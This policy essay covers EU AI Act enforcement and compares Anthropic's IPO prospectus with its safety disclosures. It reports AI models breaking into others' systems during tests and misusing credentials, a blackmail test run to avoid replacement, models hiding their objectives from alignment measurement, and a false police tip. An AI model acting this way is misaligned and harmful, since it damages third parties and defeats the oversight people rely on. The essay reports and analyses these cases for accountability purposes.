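The EU template requires dataset sizes only in broad bands. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so one dataset can be thousands of times larger than another in the same band. Open Future, a policy group that had proposed its own template, wanted precise figures. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, it welcomes the EU template's categories but calls the level of detail "watered down".

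Anthropic's summaries show how little a company may reveal within this format. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) credits Anthropic with publishing a separate summary for each model in a family, which lets readers see differences between them, whereas Google used one document for a whole family. But Anthropic gives a cut-off date for only "some data", and the lab found no list of scraped domains. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments to train Claude, and the summary does not help Reddit users find out whether that happened.

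Other companies left out the same information. The lab, based at Trinity College Dublin, found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026 and thought another 20 were missing. None of the 39 listed the websites that the company had crawled. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but did not say which of its dated editions, so researchers cannot look up the pages. The lab gave most of the summaries a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. It bases its grading on the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026).

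Some omissions may be lawful. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab acknowledges that one summary could cover both if Sol is a modified version of Luna. Companies also have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they put on the market before August 2025, and the lab did not count those summaries as missing.

Companies seem to have published summaries because enforcement was approaching. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none using the template, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. By August, each had published at least one. The prospect of a fine has been less effective at making the summaries informative.

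### Extra duties for the most advanced models

The Act places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A Claude model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations would fall below the threshold for most of SB 53's reporting duties but above the EU's. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations, so the EU can respond if developers achieve the same abilities with less computing power. The Commission says that how independently the model can act may be decisive.

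The developer of such a model has four extra duties under *Article 55*:

- Test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce the systemic risks.
- Report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".
- Protect the model and the computers that hold it against theft and attack.

These duties leave open what counts as an adequate test and how many days amount to an undue delay.

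### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the AI Office published in July 2025, fills in much of that detail. Signing it is voluntary. Its transparency chapter contains a standard Model Documentation Form, which combines the information for authorities and customers and marks which recipient is entitled to each item. The copyright chapter covers matters such as respecting websites' instructions to crawlers.

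The third chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. A company that signs it must adopt a general framework for managing these risks. Before putting a model on the market, the company must also send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report, which describes the model, the risks the company found, how it tested for them and what it did about them. Independent outsiders must normally test the model too, but the company can go without them if it searched and found nobody suitable. SB 53 requires a company only to state how far outsiders took part.

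The chapter also sets deadlines for the first report of an incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |

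A company that signed the Code must report the theft of a model's weights within five days even if nobody has been hurt, which SB 53 does not require. It must also file follow-up reports. As with reports on medicines, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. But *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, points out that the Code leaves the criteria for a serious incident unclear. A company that is unsure whether a breach was "serious" can therefore delay its report, as a listed company can while it decides whether a breach is material.

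Companies have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports, and only when this is needed to reduce risks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. SB 53 is stricter because it makes publication compulsory for the largest developers.

### What signing changes

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the Code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

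Meta still has to obey the Act. A company that signs the Code can point to it to demonstrate compliance, while one that refuses must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission must also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine. Signing does not guarantee that the Commission will find a company compliant. Only following official technical standards, once they exist, will create a legal presumption that a company complies.

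Signatories have not always reported well. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, Open Future criticised three of them for releasing new models in the EU without a proper training summary, which the Act itself requires.

### Enforcement powers and fines

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties began to apply to newly marketed models |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, took effect |
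| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Developers must bring models marketed before August 2025 into compliance |

The Omnibus mainly gave companies more time to meet separate rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in education. These rules now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks the Omnibus's amendments and shows none in the articles on developers' documents and fines.

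Since August the AI Office has been able to demand information, test a model itself and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have the model withdrawn or recalled. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million. The maximum percentage is half that of the Digital Services Act, but the fines could be far larger than SB 53's $1 million per violation.

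The Commission can impose the same fine on a company that gives incomplete or misleading answers or refuses access to its model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it asks a developer to explain and improve its practices. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, formal powers are for cases where these dialogues are not enough.

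### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked some of the most advanced developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Office also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright and contacted developers that had not published a training summary.

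In the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations. Both companies then gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The formal requests matter because the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to one. In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

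Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The Act exempts research, so any case will depend partly on whether it covers what happens during tests. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers both incidents. In the Commission's favour, Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale or use, and an agent that breaks into another company's systems has harmed someone outside the laboratory. If the lawyers are right, the EU would have little power over failures before a model goes on sale, and some of the most serious incidents of 2026 occurred during tests.

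### Is confidential disclosure enough?

Because the EU keeps what companies submit confidential, it can demand details that no company would publish, such as how it guards its model weights. Companies have also been reluctant to publish less sensitive facts. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives no figure for computing power, but the AI Office can ask for one and fine the company if the answer is false.

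The weakness is that outsiders cannot see whether the Office uses what it receives, as with the confidential outage reports of American phone companies. The training summaries are an exception because they are public. Five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab listed the models without a summary, and less than three weeks later the Commission was questioning developers that had not published one. The list may not have prompted those questions, but it let anyone judge whether the Commission was overlooking a violation. Nobody outside the Commission can make a similar list of missing Model Reports. Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, but the public cannot check whether the notice was complete or what officials did with it.

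The Office may also struggle to judge the reports. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that developers still largely decide what "safe" means, which tests count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, which companies would have to disclose but could still make for themselves. Uuk describes an open letter in which campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. Unlike readers of a system card, the Office can already check for false reports by running its own tests and taking tips from whistleblowers.

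The Commission could publish the names of the models for which it has received a Model Report, along with yearly totals of incidents by type. This would reduce the secrecy without exposing anything sensitive.

### The trade-secret argument

Developers argue that their choice of training data is a trade secret. Finding good data and working out how to combine it is expensive, and a competitor that could read the details would benefit without paying for that work. EU legislators partly accepted this argument. Recital 107, a passage explaining the Act's purpose, calls for a public summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed".

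Copyright holders reply that they cannot enforce their rights without knowing who used their work. The AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but not whether it used a particular book or article, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. An author who sues must prove that the developer used the work. The CSPLA (2024), which advises the French government on copyright, concluded that the law could go as far as requiring a list of the content used.

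The risk of lawsuits also gives developers a reason, separate from competition, to be vague about their sources. As with California's law on training data, the trade-secret argument is strongest for how a developer mixes and filters its data. It is weak for the name of a crawler, which normally identifies itself to every website it visits, or for the edition of a public archive. The AI Accountability Lab found both missing, among other facts.

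A complete list of sources would still leave out much that shapes a model. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that accountability also depends on the practices and reasoning behind a dataset. A developer might, for example, include a medical forum but filter out most of its posts. These are also the decisions competitors would most like to copy, so it is reasonable to keep them in a confidential file, provided that someone at the AI Office asks for the file and has the expertise to question its contents.

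## Anthropic's prospectus beside its safety reports

When Anthropic offered shares to the public in late 2026, it had to describe the dangers of its models to investors as well as to users and regulators. Readers can therefore compare the company's disclosures under securities law with those in its safety reports.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which consists mainly of the prospectus, on 26 October and *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later. On 18 November the registration took effect and Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 a share. Two days later Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering of 1.127 billion shares, worth about $93.5 billion at that price, had closed.

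The risk factors section of Anthropic's prospectus is about 69,800 words long, longer than the median company's whole annual report in 2013. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 15,600 words in the equivalent section of Meta's filing. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus and 38 of the more than 250 pages in SpaceX's.

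Many of the warnings are ordinary ones, such as dependence on a few large customers and local opposition to data centres. Others have little precedent in a share offering. Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes three more:

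- Claude models write a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research. Misaligned models, meaning ones that act against their developer's intentions, could sabotage that work or the training of later models.
- Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. Anthropic's ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline as a result".
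- A catastrophe could cost more than any single insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, could cover.

The cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

### Three documents for different readers

Anthropic also publishes system cards for its models and a safety framework, which sets out how it will respond as they become more dangerous.

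| | Prospectus | System card | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Investors | Customers, researchers, journalists | The public and California's regulator |
| Evidence | Audited annual accounts; warnings mostly in words | Test results, mostly from the company's own tests | Danger levels and promises that the company writes itself |
| Outside check | An accountant audits the annual accounts; banks and SEC staff question the rest | Evaluators whom the company invites | None that American law requires |
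| If it is false | Buyers can sue the company without proving intent | A possible FTC order or, if the model is above California's computing threshold, a fine of up to $1 million | A California fine of up to $1 million |

The penalties differ enormously in size. If a false statement in the prospectus came to light and the shares fell from $83 to $73 as a result, the buyers of all 1.127 billion shares could claim up to about $11.3 billion. The maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, California's frontier AI law, is about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes between July and September 2026.

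### Dangerous capabilities

In the prospectus, Anthropic states that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. It describes its safeguards as incomplete and says people have already circumvented them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Investors learn from this that the danger is real and that a disaster could damage the business. But in these statements, Anthropic doesn't name the models or quantify how much help they could give.

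A biologist or a security official would look in a system card for a measure of a model's risks. The card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model without its safeguards scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Another laboratory could try to repeat this comparison if Anthropic gave it the same version of the model.

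The prospectus is blunter than that card in one respect. In 2025 Anthropic said only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require stricter protections. The models had improved by the time of the share offering, which probably explains most of the change in wording. Still, the comparison shows that lawyers do not always make a safety statement vaguer.

If the sentence in the prospectus were false, it would most likely understate the danger, and shareholders could sue after a disaster lowered the share price. A false test result in a system card might have no similar legal consequence. SB 53 bans misleading claims about catastrophic risks from frontier models, but according to Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026 stayed below the law's computing threshold.

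### Internal use of models

System cards accompany releases, so they are a poor source on how a company uses a model before or without releasing it. SB 53 requires companies to send California summaries of internal risks, but these are confidential. Anthropic gave investors a fuller public account in its prospectus because internal use is central to its plans. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an AI safety blogger's close reading, describes the core business plan as using AI to build better AI. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

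The November amendment added a warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety framework (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Meeting the definition would trigger additional safety rules.

Investors need this information because those rules could delay products or raise costs. Everyone else might want it because it means the company expects AI to speed up AI development very soon. The warning is based on internal estimates and expectations, which outsiders cannot check.

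Securities law may also hold Anthropic to this statement more effectively than AI law does. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with California's SB 53 and described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The state can fine the company for violating the framework. If Anthropic violated only the policy, investors who had relied on the prospectus's description of it might have a stronger case than the state.

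### Past incidents

Anthropic discloses in the prospectus that, during cybersecurity tests, four of its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems belonging to others. Mills recounts one case in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed system settings and looked at an individual's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

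Anthropic had already announced that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, but the prospectus described the incidents in a document where errors carry heavier penalties. The company also had a strong reason to include them, because Facebook had been sued for presenting a misuse of data as merely hypothetical.

Anthropic also tells investors that AI models, including its own, have shown behaviour resembling blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. The Claude Opus 4 card describes one such test. Anthropic gave the model a fictional office job and let it read emails revealing that another AI would replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair in 84% of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few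 options besides blackmail and accepting its replacement. Someone who reads only the warning to investors may think that Claude has blackmailed a customer, whereas the card gives enough detail to judge how far the result applies to ordinary use.

Neither a system card nor a prospectus covers what happens after its publication. Anthropic must now report later cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K if they are material, but that rule applies to the security of the company's own systems and data, so it probably would not cover a Claude model breaking into someone else's systems.

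### Harm to shareholders and harm to others

A prospectus exists to help people decide whether to buy shares, so it covers a danger to the public only as far as the danger could cost the company money. For large disasters, the difference is easy to calculate. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion, and its products have a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage:

Expected harm to everyone: 1% × $5 trillion = $50 billion

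Expected loss to shareholders: 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, even if the company spends everything it has on compensation. The victims, their insurers or taxpayers bear the other $40 billion. Anthropic's warning about insurance, though written for investors, is therefore more alarming for the public than for them.

A prospectus can leave out harms that are too small to matter to investors. In July 2026, according to Philadelphia police officials quoted by ABC News, an Anthropic model submitted a false tip in a homicide investigation. A false accusation of murder could ruin someone's life and still be immaterial to investors in a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue.

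In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, proposes that Anthropic also file a "Public Risk Statement" on the risks its products pose to people other than its investors. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks compiled in a research collaboration with Oxfam. The prospectus mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills that can follow. Under his proposal, Anthropic would have to report who checks the AI's work and whether those people have enough time, records and authority to overrule it.

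Chakravorti bases the proposal partly on Anthropic's legal form. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. Delaware already requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served the public, but Chakravorti criticizes Anthropic's disclosures for describing effort instead of results.

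The existing duty is weak. The company has to report only every two years, and it owes the report to shareholders. Only shareholders can sue over the balance the company strikes, so a person harmed by a false police tip cannot. In a listed company, shareholders who sue need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, which is about 24,100 shares at the offering price.

The proposal is less convincing about what Anthropic should report. Chakravorti's examples of missing harms include a Dutch fraud algorithm that wrongly flagged people, a Polish doctor whose skills eroded and a Kenyan worker who labelled disturbing text. None of these cases seems to involve an Anthropic product. A company can reasonably report harms from its own models and suppliers, but requiring it to describe the harms of AI in general would produce another long list of warnings.

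The yearly risk assessments under Europe's Digital Services Act offer a tested format. An American state that copied them would face the same free-speech objection as California's social media law, so requiring companies to report counts of confirmed incidents would be legally safer than requiring a general essay on the harms of AI.

### Does liability make the prospectus more reliable?

Before the filing, The State of AI, a website about the industry, contrasted informal warnings by Anthropic's staff with the company's coming prospectus. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, had put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade above 10%, and had written that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In the prospectus, the company would have to tell the SEC what it believed the risks were, and its officers and directors would sign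 the document.

The strict liability rules for registration statements cover the people who signed and the underwriters, the banks that sell the shares. Rijo counts 22 underwriters on the cover. Many people therefore had a financial reason to ask whether the account of the hacking incidents was complete. Nobody outside Anthropic has a comparable stake in the accuracy of a system card.

The threat of a lawsuit is much less effective for estimates of future danger. Companies add warnings so freely that a warning is weak evidence that managers expect the event. In Omnicare v. Laborers (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, although it can mislead if the company omits important facts about its basis. So a company that writes "we believe our safeguards are appropriate" is harder to sue than one that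 reports a wrong number.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing considerably plays down the danger. In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as routine, and understates what it would sacrifice for safety. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible to investors.

The wording supports the first part of the criticism, because "concerns have been raised" does not show whether Anthropic's leaders share those concerns. Nolan recalls that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic's filing uses the word "could", which fits a risk of that size as well as it fits a risk of one in a million. The wording has an innocent explanation, because a company need not adopt its employees' personal guesses, and forecasts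 in a first share offering get no special protection from lawsuits. But readers would have learned more about how worried Anthropic's leaders are from their public remarks.

The criticism is less persuasive on internal use. Anthropic tells investors directly that its models could corrupt its own safety research and that the company may become less able to detect this. Not every company would regard such statements as bad for sales, either. Ortutay observes that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point.

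Liability may also make a company less candid elsewhere. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic warns investors that its statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", which could include statements in a system card. In a 1998 case against the drug company Carter-Wallace, a federal appeals court held that advertisements in medical journals could support a securities fraud claim if market professionals used them to value the shares. Analysts read system cards for the same purpose. Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, its lawyers have more reason to check the figures in a card and to remove any that the law does not require.

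### Auditing the accounts and checking the safety claims

The financial parts of the prospectus show how much detail common rules can produce. Anthropic reported commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. It attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. For the first half of the year, it reported a net loss of $80.7 billion but an operating loss of only $693 million. Mowshowitz explains that the business generated cash and that the difference between the two losses came from revaluing investors' notes as the company's shares rose. An outsider could work out this difference because accounting rules require companies to report operating and net losses separately.

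An independent accountant audits the annual figures, but not the interim ones for 2026. No equivalent rules govern how Anthropic reports a decline in its ability to measure alignment, so it can describe the problem without giving a figure.

Anthropic and OpenAI have let outsiders look more closely at their safety work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

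| | Auditor of annual accounts | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does American law require it? | Yes | No | No |
| Who pays? | The company, which must publish the fees | METR's stated policy has been to take no payment for evaluations | The same policy for METR; no law makes OpenAI publish what it pays the others |
| What governs the work? | Published auditing standards | An agreement with Anthropic | An agreed scope for each assessor |
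| Can the company change or delay the report? | It cannot edit the auditor's opinion | It can require narrow redactions but has no veto | It can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Which public body oversees the checker? | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, under the SEC | None | None |

METR's policy removes one conflict of interest that accounting firms have, but METR has accepted free model access and computing credits from AI companies, and it depends on their goodwill to keep its access. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so it has a stake in a firm that assesses Anthropic's competitor.

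It is reasonable for companies to have the power to redact a password or an unpatched security flaw, but that power is more troubling when the company also decides what counts as confidential. Delaying a report can matter just as much as redacting it, because a report on a dangerous model is most useful before millions of people start using the model. OpenAI can only request delays, but an assessor that hopes to renew its agreement may find it hard to refuse. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access than METR and have more limited rights to publish.

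Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners, however, are public officials who can demand records and press a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot send them away. METR's advantage is that it can publish its findings, whereas bank examiners' reports are confidential. If a listed company dismisses its auditor, it must file a Form 8-K and disclose any recent disagreements over the accounts. No specific rule would require Anthropic to explain why METR's staff had left.

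Even an evaluator with full access cannot check everything. An accountant who doubts a company's cash balance can ask the bank, but an evaluator who suspects that a model is concealing its objectives has no independent record to consult and faces the same measurement problem that Anthropic describes to investors. Embedded staff can still establish whether the company ran the tests it reported, left out bad results or overruled employees who objected to a release. The answers would let readers trust a system card more.

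Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a sign that Anthropic will keep embedded evaluators on its own initiative, but will slow AI development only if the rest of the industry does too. Companies currently choose who examines their safety claims, though California's new register of AI auditors could become a first form of public oversight for embedded evaluators.
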